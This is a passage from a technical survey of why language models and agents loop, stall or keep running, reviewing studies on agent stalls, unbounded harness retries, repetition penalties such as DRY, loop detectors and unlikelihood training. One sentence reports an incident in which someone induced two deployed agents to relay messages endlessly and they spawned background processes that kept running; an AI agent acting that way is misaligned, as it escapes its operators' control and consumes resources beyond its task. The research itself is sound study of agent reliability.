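To find out which factor triggers loops, researchers would have to test all eight combinations of two topics, two kinds of input and two kinds of instruction. The model could write about its own processing or about the tides. At each turn, the software could return only the model's last reply or add a new paragraph from an outside source. The instruction could ask for ten observations in total or tell the model to keep going. In all eight conditions, the model would need the same working way to end the run.

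The researchers would count verbatim loops, semantic loops and outputs that reach the cap separately, with readers who do not know the condition judging the semantic loops. To detect a rise in the loop rate from 10% to 20% with the usual error limits (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), each side of a comparison needs about

7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196 runs

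Each factor splits the eight conditions into two groups of four, so about 50 runs per condition, or 400 in total, would be enough. Testing whether self-reference matters more when the model sees only its own text would take about four times as many runs.

If self-reference is the trigger, the model should loop more when writing about itself than about the tides, even when it is given outside text and a clear end. If the lack of new input is responsible, adding the outside paragraphs should reduce loops on both topics. If the lack of a clear end is responsible, asking for ten observations should reduce loops on both topics. Running the experiment on Olmo's base model and on checkpoints from each later stage would show when in training any of these differences appears.

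## How do autonomous agents stall, repeat themselves or run on?

An agent can get stuck because of the model, which picks each action, or because of the harness, which keeps calling the model. The model's part is easiest to see in agents without a task, because they have to find their own work.

### Agents without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents a memory for notes and told them they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each time an agent finished a response, the harness called it again with its full history, and the agent's last response served as a note to itself. Agents could also message a human operator, who gave short replies. Szeider ran six models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) three times each, for ten cycles per run.

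The 18 runs followed three patterns:

- In seven runs, the agent built something. One o3 agent invented a search algorithm modelled on ant colonies, planned a test for it and then looked for bugs in its own code.
- In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its notes about itself.
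- In seven runs, the agent philosophised about its own nature. An Opus agent went from the Ship of Theseus to theories of consciousness, and finished with the thought that its exchange with the operator was finite.

GPT-5 and o3 built projects in all six of their runs, and Opus philosophised in all three of its runs. This matches the self-dialogues, in which Opus 4.1 mostly discussed consciousness and GPT-5.2 designed frameworks. But with only three runs per model, a behaviour that appeared every time could have a true rate as low as 37%.

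Szeider reports no run that collapsed into a loop. Even if none did, the true rate could be as high as 15%, and ten cycles may be too few for a loop to develop. The harness also compared each agent's reflections and warned the agent when they became too similar, though it rarely did. Some agents also received new material from the operator. The Sonnet agents sent 8.3 messages per run on average, and the Opus agent took its closing theme from the operator's remark about being mortal. But the o3 agents sent only 0.7 messages per run and kept making progress on their projects, so agents did not need outside input to keep going over ten cycles. The experiment could not show whether an agent would stop on its own, because the harness called it again after every response.

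A much smaller model repeated itself more. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) tested an agent, built on Qwen3-4B, that proposed its own tasks, solved them and saved notes to a file. When the prompt encouraged exploration, the agent often got stuck reading the same files. Without supervision, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square numbers.

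Some of its repetition came from poor record-keeping. Each run began with an empty history, so the agent knew about earlier work only from its notes. Sometimes it solved a task without noting that it had done so, or noted the result but not the task, and then proposed the same task in the next run. The tasks were most varied when the prompt asked it to record the task, the action and the result together. Nachkov and colleagues describe these behaviours without counting them.

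### Agents with a long task

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can discover hidden rules in three simulated settings, a task that requires many experiments. In one setting, a genetics laboratory, the agent crosses alien organisms to find out how they inherit their traits. The five models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, all from 2024 or 2025. The best averaged 14.33 points out of 100, compared with 26.52 for human participants.

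Luo and colleagues attribute many of the failures to "in-context locking", in which an agent holds on to its first assumptions and habits and stops adjusting to new results. In the genetics laboratory, for example, DeepSeek-V3 crossed a blue organism with a white one, wrote a note about the offspring, looked up their traits, and then repeated the process for dozens of steps. Each time, it wrote nearly the same note, claiming that the offspring confirmed incomplete dominance or co-dominance, in which neither colour fully hides the other. Blue in fact completely dominates white, but repeating the cross could not correct the mistake because the agent read every result as support for it.

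As evidence of locking, Luo and colleagues measured the entropy of GLM-4.5's next-token predictions during its runs. The median fell steadily in all three settings, then rose slightly at the end, when the agent wrote its final answer. Entropy also falls in verbatim loops, but this similarity is weak evidence of a shared cause, because an agent making good progress also reuses tool names, formats and identification numbers, which become easier to predict as examples accumulate. Comparing stuck and successful runs of the same length would separate the two explanations, but the published curves do not distinguish stuck runs from successful ones.

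Some of the looping may also come from making an agent continue after it has run out of ideas. When DeepSeek-V3 had to carry out 25 experiments in the genetics laboratory, it averaged about 71 tool calls. When it could submit its answer at any time, it averaged about 12 and scored slightly higher. Newman and colleagues' networks similarly repeated themselves when they could not choose the end token. More steps didn't reliably help GLM-4.5 either. In a puzzle about letters on a grid, its score rose to 7.30 with 125 steps but fell to 6.56 with 150. In the genetics laboratory, it did best with the lowest step limit, 25.

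In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) estimated how many web-agent failures involve repetition. They analysed failed runs on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and counted a run as stuck midway if its last few actions were identical or if a short sequence of actions and pages kept recurring. By this definition, between 42% and 49% of failed runs were stuck for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the open model Gemma 3 12B and a version of Gemma fine-tuned on human demonstrations. In a small check, the automatic classifier agreed with human labels on all ten stuck runs.

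The study's introduction gives "nearly 50%" as a share of all Gemini's runs, but the detailed analysis gives it as a share of failures, so the share of all runs must be lower. The classifier first checks whether the agent ended the task wrongly, so an agent that repeated itself for a while and then gave up counts as having stopped at the wrong page. The stuck category therefore mostly contains agents that never stopped by themselves.

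The classifier is also meant to identify the action that led to each failure. For a stuck run, it marks the step where the agent entered the loop, not the repetitions that followed. This makes sense because a wrong link chosen several steps earlier may leave the agent on a page where no action can complete the task. Gemini succeeded about 10 percentage points more often when it compared its progress with a list of subgoals at each step, which suggests that losing track of the task contributed to its failures.

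*HORIZON*, a benchmark from April 2026, covers more kinds of work but is less useful for counting loops. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in all four areas: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As they made the tasks longer step by step, success fell slowly at first and then sharply. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it, so that a stuck agent's repeated actions don't count towards it. Buying suitable headphones online has a length of eight, even if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one of them.

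A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories. On 40 runs, its labels agreed well with a human annotator's, with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Failures that arise while a run unfolds, such as planning errors, made up 72.5% of the total. No category covers repetition. An agent that keeps clicking an element that doesn't respond falls under the accumulation of earlier errors, while a robot that repeatedly drops a block because it hasn't noticed a faulty gripper falls under problems with the environment. Readers therefore can't tell from the published shares how many agents got stuck in a loop.

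All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the reported rates are a poor guide to how often agents in late 2026 get stuck, although the behaviours may persist.

### Teams of agents

When several agents work together, one may repeat work that another has already done, or none may recognise that the job is finished. Both problems appear in MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure that Cemri and Pan (2025) developed with colleagues in Berkeley, based on more than 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent systems. On the project's page, Cemri, Pan and Stoica describe step repetition as looping and unawareness of termination conditions as failing to stop.

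Step repetition and unawareness of termination are two of the three most common failures in MAST, according to Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026). They account for 15.7% and 12.4% of the failures the researchers identified, or 28.1% together. These are shares of failures, not of all runs. Premature stopping is less common, at 6.2% in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026). That paper presents the percentages as results from its own agents, but its shares for repetition and termination are identical to MAST's, so they are more likely to be copied figures than an independent confirmation.

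The same paper's own results show that repetition isn't always harmful. Step repetition occurred in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. By contrast, repeats were associated with more failures in Chen and colleagues' tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. But their definition was stricter than MAST's, which depends on a judgement about whether a step repeats earlier work. A broad definition may include useful steps, such as going back to earlier evidence in an investigation.

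*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition, in MAST's sense, presupposes a shared process and does not arise when each agent has its own context. But agents can still keep each other running by exchanging messages. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an incident with OpenClaw, a deployed system of agents, in which someone got two agents to relay messages to each other indefinitely. The agents also created background processes that kept running. Their plans had no condition for ending the exchange and no check for loops.

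### Endless loops in the harness

A fault in the harness can keep an agent running even if the model has no tendency to repeat itself. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for such faults without running the agents. Their program, IAL-Scan, looks for paths where model or tool output can trigger another model call, then checks whether a limit covers the whole path. It reported 74 possible endless loops. The researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, and rejected the other six as false alarms.

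| Type of loop | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error, without a limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls, without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents, without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflows that return to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that start the process again | 7 |
| Other feedback between agents or evaluators | 5 |

One of the retry loops is in LiteRAG, whose planner asks a model for a plan in a format that the software can read. The loop works as follows:

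1. The code sets a variable called `success` to false and asks the model for a plan.
2. If the software can't read the answer, the code discards the error and leaves `success` false.
3. If it can read the plan but rejects it, the code sets `success` back to false.
4. As long as `success` is false, the code asks the model again.

There is no limit on the number of attempts, the time or the tokens. A developer could easily miss this fault in testing. If each attempt fails independently with probability f, then

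average number of calls = 1 / (1 − f)

chance of needing more than n calls = fⁿ

Repeated attempts at the same request are not independent. If they were, the planner would make 1.11 calls on average with f = 0.1, and more than ten only once in 10 billion requests. But if the prompt stays the same and the model uses greedy decoding, it will normally write the same unreadable answer every time. Most requests then finish on the first call, but a few loop endlessly.

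Other loops become more expensive as they continue. In a project called bisheng, the code calls a model that can request web searches, adds each request to the conversation and calls the model again. It stops only when the model no longer requests a search. If the conversation starts with c tokens and each round adds d, the model has to read this many tokens in n calls:

n × c + d × n(n − 1)/2

Suppose an agent's first call sends the model 2,000 tokens, and each later call resends all of the previous input plus 500 more tokens. Ten calls then require 42,500 tokens of input in total, but a hundred require about 2.7 million, or 63 times as many. Caching the results of earlier processing can reduce the computation, but the conversation may still outgrow the model's context window.

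The harness can also worsen the model's own tendency to repeat itself. When the model returns an empty answer, an assistant from Nvidia adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on retries. After 20 failures, the conversation contains 20 copies of that message. Self-reinforcement could make another empty answer more likely, although Hou and colleagues did not test this.

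Many agent frameworks let developers limit the number of steps, but developers sometimes leave the limit out or apply it to the wrong part of the code. A limit on one agent's turns, for example, doesn't stop an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent. All 68 confirmed cases lacked an effective limit on the path that repeats.

The affected projects make up only 0.7% of those searched, but this figure doesn't measure how often agents run on. The program can't detect an agent that keeps making useless choices within a correctly limited loop, and it may have missed other faults in the code. But a loop that could run forever may never do so in practice. Such failures do happen in deployed systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents that includes runaway loops and unlimited retries.

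### Work that continues after success

An agent may also continue because it keeps finding fault with finished work. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two small, older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, to repair short C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They used 20 problems with 40 submissions each, some correct and some not. In each round, the model saw only the current program, without test results or a record of earlier changes. It could change the program or, in one version of the experiment, reply that there was nothing to fix.

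Wang-Lin and colleagues ran hidden tests on the program after each round. The repair rate is the share of incorrect programs that became correct in one round, and the damage rate is the share of correct programs that became incorrect. The table shows both for runs that started with a correct program, at a temperature of 0.7:

| Model | Type of change | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
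| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | one small edit | 2.0% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | rewrite of the whole file | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | one small edit | 0.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | rewrite of the whole file | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The long-term effect depends on both rates. Let c be the share of programs that are correct, α the repair rate and β the damage rate. After the next round, the share is

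c × (1 − β) + (1 − c) × α

and over many rounds it approaches α/(α + β). With Gemini's rates for small edits, a set of correct programs would be 78% correct after one round, 15% after ten and about 8% in the long run. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that all programs are equally easy to damage and repair. In one configuration, the models repaired programs at a higher rate than they damaged them. When Gemini rewrote whole files that were incorrect at the start, using greedy decoding, the repair rate was 10.1% and the damage rate 7.3%.

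With greedy decoding, many runs ended in a cycle. In one example, Gemini changed a calculation from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, and in the next round changed it back. Each time, its explanation for the change described an error in the version it was about to insert. The model was given only the current program, so it had no way to detect that it was undoing its own work. Some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program. If a harness stops such a cycle after a fixed number of rounds, whether the final program is correct depends on whether that number is odd or even.

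Small edits produced more and longer cycles than whole-file rewrites. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that the model may tend to write a correct program in one particular way. It can switch to that version at once when it rewrites the whole file, but with small edits it keeps working on a version it treats as wrong. They did not test this explanation. Random sampling makes an exact cycle less certain, but the models still changed correct programs at a temperature of 0.7.

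To study the tendency to edit, the researchers compared Qwen's activations for programs it confidently judged faulty with those for programs it judged correct, and used the difference as a direction for steering the model. Steering against this direction stopped all editing, so the model neither broke correct programs nor fixed faulty ones. It even accepted a program that printed "Hello, Word!" instead of "Hello, World!". Steering the other way led it to write that a working program was correct and also that it contained a bug. The direction therefore controls how readily the model reports faults without affecting how well it recognises them.

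Other models also make needless repairs, and not only in C++. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) tested repairs to formal descriptions of logic and planning problems. When a language model looked for the errors, the repairs broke 11.8% of the descriptions that had been correct (1,006 of 8,559), compared with 1.3% when a conventional program looked for them. Overall, repairs based on a model's diagnosis broke more descriptions than they fixed, but the balance varied by task. On one set of logic problems, Anthropic's Haiku model fixed 12.7% of all descriptions and broke 5.7%. Asking a model to check its work again can therefore help, but if it reports another fault, that is weak evidence that the work is unfinished.

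### Which stalls work like verbatim loops?

An agent's stall can involve the self-reinforcement found in verbatim loops only if the model still sees its earlier steps.

| Stall | Are earlier rounds visible? | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 repeats the same kind of cross | yes | copying earlier steps, or a wrong belief |
| A web agent repeats a click | yes | copying earlier steps, or an unchanged page |
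| Nvidia's assistant retries after empty answers | yes | no retry limit, perhaps with copying |
| Qwen3-4B proposes a task it has finished | only through its notes | no record of the task |
| Gemini reverses its last edit | no | each version leads to the opposite edit |

The first two cases come closest to a verbatim loop. Tool calls are text, so an earlier call can make the same call more likely, just as an earlier sentence can. But none of these studies measured whether a tool call becomes more probable each time the agent repeats it. Researchers could test this by removing the repeated steps from a stuck run's history. If copying sustains the stall, the repeated action should become less likely. If the agent has misunderstood the genetics, or if the page hasn't changed, the agent will probably choose the same action again.

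Gemini's editing cycle is closer to the paraphrase cycles described earlier than to the verbatim loop it resembles, because each version leads the model back to the other. In some rounds of the same experiment, Gemini did produce verbatim loops, filling the program with comments that repeated the same sentence about the original calculation. These loops occurred within a single output, with every earlier copy in the model's context.

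The two mechanisms require opposite remedies. In *UltraHorizon*, GLM-4.5 made better use of long runs when the harness cleared its full history and had it reread its notes. Clearing the history would help if the model was repeating patterns from it, but the paper measured scores rather than loops. Qwen3-4B, however, repeated finished tasks because its notes were incomplete, and Gemini reversed its own edits because it had no record of them. A harness that deletes old steps to prevent copying still has to keep a record of what the agent has tried and finished.

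## What can stop a loop while the model is running?

Software can counter a loop by changing how it picks the next token or by checking the text as the model writes it. With an agent, it can also check each action before calling the model again. Most of these measures detect exact repetition and are much weaker against semantic loops. The experiments on these measures did not use self-referential instructions.

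### How sampling can close the exit

Nucleus (top-p) sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a threshold of combined probability that is often 0.9 or 0.95. This excludes improbable nonsense, but it can also make a loop inescapable, because once the repeated token's probability reaches the threshold, no other token can be drawn. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. They gave 11 open models texts repeated up to 200 times. With a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the texts, depending on the model, were still locked at every token in the last ten repetitions. None were locked in this way when the software sampled from all tokens.

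Sampling from all tokens helps less than this suggests. At its recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped until the 3,000-token limit in 59 of 360 structured outputs, such as tables and JSON records. Without the threshold, at the same temperature of 0.6, it still did so in 53. The model could leave the loop at every step, but the probability was too low for it to do so within 3,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1, such loops disappeared in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of outputs with at least 90% of the requested items fell from 52.8% to 23.1%.

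### Penalties on repeated tokens

A penalty lowers the logit z of every token that has already occurred. The common forms are:

- repetition penalty: z becomes z/θ if z is positive and z × θ if it is negative
- presence penalty: z becomes z − β
- frequency penalty: z becomes z − α × (number of earlier occurrences)

A stricter rule, n-gram blocking, excludes any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text.

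To break a loop, a penalty has to overcome the repeated token's lead over the other tokens, which grows with repetition. In Chen and Wang's models, the typical lead over all other tokens combined was between 6 and 18 logits after 200 repetitions. A presence penalty of 1 stays the same however often a token repeats, and in ten of the 11 models it left at least 77% of the texts stuck in a loop. A frequency penalty that counts the whole text increases with each repetition, and it eventually broke all the loops. But it also penalizes words that have to recur. On structured prompts, even a weak frequency penalty reduced the share of requested items that Llama-3.1-8B produced, from 66.1% to 43.3%.

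The repetition penalty also treats positive and negative logits differently, so adding the same number to every logit can change the penalty's effect, even though the shift alone leaves the probabilities unchanged. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, ran five models twice, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. At θ = 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the greedily chosen tokens differed between the two runs. The same setting can therefore have very different effects on different models. The penalty can also corrupt structured output. For 200 real JSON formats, the share of valid outputs from a coding model fell from 97% without a penalty to 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3.

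### The DRY rule

Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, evaluate a more selective rule called DRY, which several programs for running open models already include. It penalises a token only if that token would extend an exact copy of earlier text. For each candidate token, let n be the length of the longest run of tokens at the end of the text that also occurs earlier, followed by that candidate. Then

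new logit = z − λ × bⁿ⁻ᴸ if n ≥ L, and z otherwise

With the usual settings of λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and L = 2, the penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens and about 70 for a match of ten. Matches stop at "sequence breakers", which are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. DRY never penalises the breakers themselves, because formatted text has to repeat them.

This short passage of code shows how the rules differ:

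```
total = total + price * count
total = total + price * extra
return total
```

Suppose each name and symbol is one token. Wherever the code needs a token that has already occurred, the model gives that token a logit of 12 and the best unused token a logit of 10. Without a penalty, greedy decoding writes the code correctly.

A repetition penalty of 1.3 lowers the score of `total` from 12 to 9.2, which puts it below a token that has not been used yet. After `return`, the model might then write `result`, a variable that does not exist. Hollows shows that the correct token drops from first place when its lead over an unused token is smaller than z × (1 − 1/θ), where z is its score before the penalty and θ is the penalty. That limit is 2.8 here but only 1.1 at θ = 1.1, so `total` would stay first with the lower penalty.

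DRY does not affect `total` after `return`, because `return` has not occurred before and there is nothing to match. But the second line starts as a copy of the first, so the penalty builds up:

| Next token in line two | Matching tokens before it | DRY penalty | Remaining logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `=` | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| `total` | 2 | 0.8 | 11.2 |
| `+` | 3 | 1.4 | 10.6 |
| `price` | 4 | 2.45 | 9.55 |

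At `price`, the logit falls below 10, so the model might write `cost` instead. DRY therefore leaves single names alone but can alter longer expressions that have to be repeated. Chen and Wang found such an error in a maths problem, where Qwen3-4B running with DRY derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer.

### What DRY achieves and what it costs

Weidmann and colleagues tested DRY on 16,566 outputs from three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured the share of tokens that extended an exact copy of at least four earlier tokens. They also tested Llama-3-70B on MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

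| Method | Tokens extending a copy | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% | 8.95 | 92.1% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 8.61 | 88.4% |
| 4-gram blocking | 4.3% | 8.12 | 81.2% |
| DRY | 6.5% | 8.97 | 92.0% |

DRY cut copying by 47% without lowering either score. A control that penalised random tokens as often as DRY intervened had almost no effect (12.1%), so DRY's effect depends on which tokens it penalises. In a blind comparison, people preferred DRY's output for avoiding loops in 48% of cases and the unpenalised output in 7%. The rest were ties.

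However, the 47% doesn't show how many runaway outputs DRY prevents, because the measure counts exactly what DRY penalises and the outputs were at most 256 tokens long. Chen and Wang allowed up to 3,000 tokens and counted loops directly. In 1,780 outputs, DRY reduced the number of loops from 233 to 109.

They also found that DRY reduced accuracy much more in small models. On MATH-500, a harder set of maths problems, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 68.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 50.2% to 38.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B reached the token limit on 58 of the 85 problems it no longer solved, so a rule against loops can itself cause runaway generation. Part of the loss came from matching against the last 4,096 tokens, whereas Weidmann and colleagues used 1,024. With the shorter range, Qwen3-4B was still 9.2 points below its normal accuracy.

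All 109 remaining loops had at most seven tokens between breakers. Each breaker resets the match, so the penalty has a ceiling, which is 4.3 for runs of six tokens and 13.1 for runs of eight. Short JSON records and lines of dialogue can therefore repeat forever. Chen and Wang's remedy ignores breakers and counts how often a token has already followed the same 24 tokens. If that number is c, the penalty is

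0.8 × 3ᶜ⁻² for c ≥ 2

In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 150 loops reached the limit under DRY alone, one under the count rule alone, and none under both. The count rule alone also kept maths accuracy at its normal level. But no rule of this kind can distinguish unwanted loops from repetition the user wants. On verbatim copying tasks, DRY reduced the success rate from over 90% to about 10%, and adding the count rule did not improve it.

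### Loops in a production system

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that uses a model to explain banking software code. The model sometimes repeated business rules, the name of a function, or the word `endif` in diagrams until it reached the output cap. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, solved the problem only with early stopping, a setting that ends the search as soon as enough candidates (here, five) are complete.

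| Decoding | Runs | Runs with loops | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 22 | 77.3% | 91.9 minutes |
| Beam search without early stopping | 10 | 60% | 73.5 minutes |
| Beam search with early stopping | 20 | 0% | 27.8 minutes |

The gain comes mainly from early stopping, which accepts finished texts promptly, since beam search without it still looped in most runs. There were no loops in 20 runs with early stopping, but the true loop rate could still be as high as 14%. The running time is also unclear, because it is listed as 33.2 minutes for beam search with five candidates in another part of the study. Beam search needs about five times as much memory for the text being processed.

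A presence penalty of 1.2 reduced loops in the business rules from 9 of 30 cases to none, but did not solve the other two problems. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a fixed penalty may be too small when the model strongly favours another `endif`.

### Detecting a loop as it happens

Unlike a penalty, a detector leaves normal text unchanged until it raises an alarm. The simplest detectors match repeated text. The detector in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) finds the nearest earlier copy of the last 64 characters and treats the distance between the two copies as the length of one cycle. It then follows the pattern backwards and reports a loop if the pattern covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. Lazaridis and colleagues require only three exact repetitions of a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens. Their rule would catch the sentence about the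 quick brown fox after three copies, compared with about 44 for the 2,000-character rule, but it would also flag a chorus that repeats one line three times. Both rules need very little computation, but like all exact matching, they miss loops in numbered lists because the numbers change.

Compressing the end of the text takes almost as little computation and still detects repetition with small variations. Its main weakness is false alarms on tables, which made up 11 of the 12 false alarms that van Strien read in one collection. *LZ Penalty* (2025) uses compression as a penalty instead of an alarm. It calculates how much each possible next token would lengthen the compressed text and lowers the relative score of tokens that add little.

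Duan and colleagues found that a model's reasoning becomes circular before whole sentences repeat, so monitoring its activations can give an earlier warning. But this monitoring requires access to the model's internals and a trained classifier.

### What to do after an alarm

If the answer was complete before the loop began, the software can cut off the repetition and keep the rest. Otherwise it can start again. Loop-Retry, a method in *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026), checks maths answers once, after a quarter of the token budget. If the last 256 tokens are too repetitive, it stops and retries, unless the text already contains a marked final answer. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, this saves up to 12,288 tokens per loop. It misses loops that start after the check. The second attempt needs some randomness, because greedy decoding would normally produce the same text again.

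Rewinding keeps more of the work. When an unwanted string appears, the *Antislop* sampler goes back and continues differently. To escape a loop, the software should return to a point before the first copy, since any remaining copies make another more likely. It may have to go back further, because in the problem about divisibility by 22, even the stronger teacher model looped when it continued from text full of repeated mistakes.

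For agents, restarting with a summary has the best evidence. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. After a failed tool call, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the history. With four possible actions, this raised the probability of repeating the failed call from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and the text of the call itself accounted for 83% of the effect. The study measures copying in agents directly, but only for one failed call at a time.

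Gumaan then compared several remedies:

- Telling the model not to repeat the call did not reduce repetition.
- Deleting the failed call and retrying made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model received the same input that had led to the error.
- Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect and all exact repeats under greedy decoding.

A summary should therefore explain what failed without quoting it. The copying effect weakened as the models grew, so large models may benefit less.

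### Limits and checks around an agent

A harness needs at least one limit that applies whatever the model does. The endless loops that Hou and colleagues found had no such limit. A step cap limits the number of actions but not their cost. The agent described earlier adds 500 tokens to its conversation with each call, so at $3 per million tokens, its input costs about 13 cents for ten calls and $8 for a hundred. A token cap limits this growth, and a spending cap can also cover paid tools and other agents working on the same task. Any cap can interrupt a long task that is going well, so the harness should save the agent's state and let a person extend the limit.

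Caps also stop loops late. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly tried to read a file that did not exist. The step limit was too coarse to catch this, so the developers added a check that turns each tool call and its arguments into a short code, or hash, and compares it with the last 20. Identical calls have identical hashes, which lets the check catch such a loop within three repetitions.

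Small, meaningless changes can defeat this check. If an agent adds a space to a search or requests lines 1 to 101 instead of 1 to 100, the hash changes. Chen and Wang's models put extra spaces into later copies of a note when DRY penalised exact copies. Comparing the state of the files has similar problems, since a new timestamp or a reworded comment looks like progress. An agent that switches back and forth between two versions of a program also changes the file every time, so the harness has to compare the file with all earlier versions, not only the last. Ignoring spaces, timestamps and comments would help, but a harness that ignores too much will treat two different searches as the same.

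The opposite error is to interrupt an agent that is waiting. If an agent checks on an hour-long job every minute, a limit of three identical calls would stop the agent after about three minutes. A better solution is a waiting tool that returns only when the job ends or a deadline passes, so the agent makes one call. If the agent has to keep checking, the harness can exempt those checks from the repeat limit and give them a separate time limit.

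*AgentLoop* (2026) describes a check based on usefulness instead of repetition. It assesses whether the answer is complete, what evidence is missing and whether another tool call is likely to supply it. This could distinguish useful exploration from unproductive loops, but it depends on correctly judging what is missing.

After an alarm, a prompt to wrap up may be enough to end the loop. In *RADAgent* (2026), an agent for analysing genetic data tended to repeat a tool call instead of finishing. The harness prompted it to write a summary, which ended 12 of 14 loops. In the other two, the agent reached its call limit, and a program that checks the files on disk took over. With so few cases, the true success rate of the prompt could be anywhere from 57% to 98%. The result doesn't contradict Gumaan's finding about instructions, because this harness gave the agent something else to do instead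 of only forbidding the repetition.

Such an outside test is also a better sign of completion than the form of the model's reply. According to *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), OpenHands marks a task as finished when the model replies with text and no tool call, so a progress report could end the job early. A harness can instead run a program's tests or check that the required file exists and has the right format. If the test still fails after a nudge or a restart, the harness should hand the task to a person, with a list of what the agent tried, the last error and the amount spent.

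### Faults that remain

Sampling rules can only choose among continuations to which the model already assigns some probability. They help when a good next step is slightly less probable than the loop. They help much less when the model has not learned how to continue, as with small reasoning models on hard problems.

Preventing exact copies can also turn a verbatim loop into near-repetition. When Chen and Wang added their count rule to DRY, more of Qwen3-4B's structured outputs consisted mostly of near-duplicate lines without a verbatim loop (12.2%, up from 8.9%). The share with either kind of repetition still fell from 21.1% to 14.4%.

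Penalties can also reduce accuracy on tasks that seldom cause loops. On 24 structured tasks with known answers, loops were rare even without a penalty, but DRY lowered Qwen3-4B's score for correct records from 31.3% to 18.6%. For work that requires exact names or repeated expressions, it is therefore safer to run a detector throughout and apply a penalty only after it flags a loop.

None of these token rules would reliably end an exchange of farewells between two copies of a model, because the wording can keep changing. A turn limit would end it, but only at an arbitrary point.

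## How can a model be trained to stop at the right point?

Penalties and detectors have to act on every output because they don't change the model's tendency to repeat itself or run on. Training can change that tendency, but a model that learns to avoid loops may also learn to stop too soon. Early training methods only lowered the probability of repeated words. Newer ones target the token that starts a loop or the decision to stop.

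### Unlikelihood training and DITTO

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a second term to the ordinary training loss:

loss = −log p(correct next token) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over negative candidates c, which are tokens the model should avoid. In the basic version, these are all the tokens that have already occurred in the text, except the correct next one. A candidate with a probability of 0.1 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 2.3, so the penalty falls mainly on repeated tokens to which the model gives a high probability.

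Human text contains few loops to learn from, so a second version uses the model's own output. The model continues a passage for 100 tokens with greedy decoding, and training penalises every token that belongs to a repeated phrase. This stage took only 1,500 updates. The table shows the results on Wikipedia text:

| Training | Repeated 4-grams, greedy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.64 |
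| Penalty on earlier tokens | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Penalty on the model's own repetitions | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both penalties to the ordinary one in 82% of comparisons. When the ordinary model used nucleus sampling instead, the share fell to 59% and the preference was not statistically significant, so for these raters, changing the decoding rule achieved much of what the training did.

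Xu and colleagues found that the model trained with both unlikelihood penalties often wrote text that had little to do with the passage it was continuing. They also found that self-reinforcement persisted after the training.

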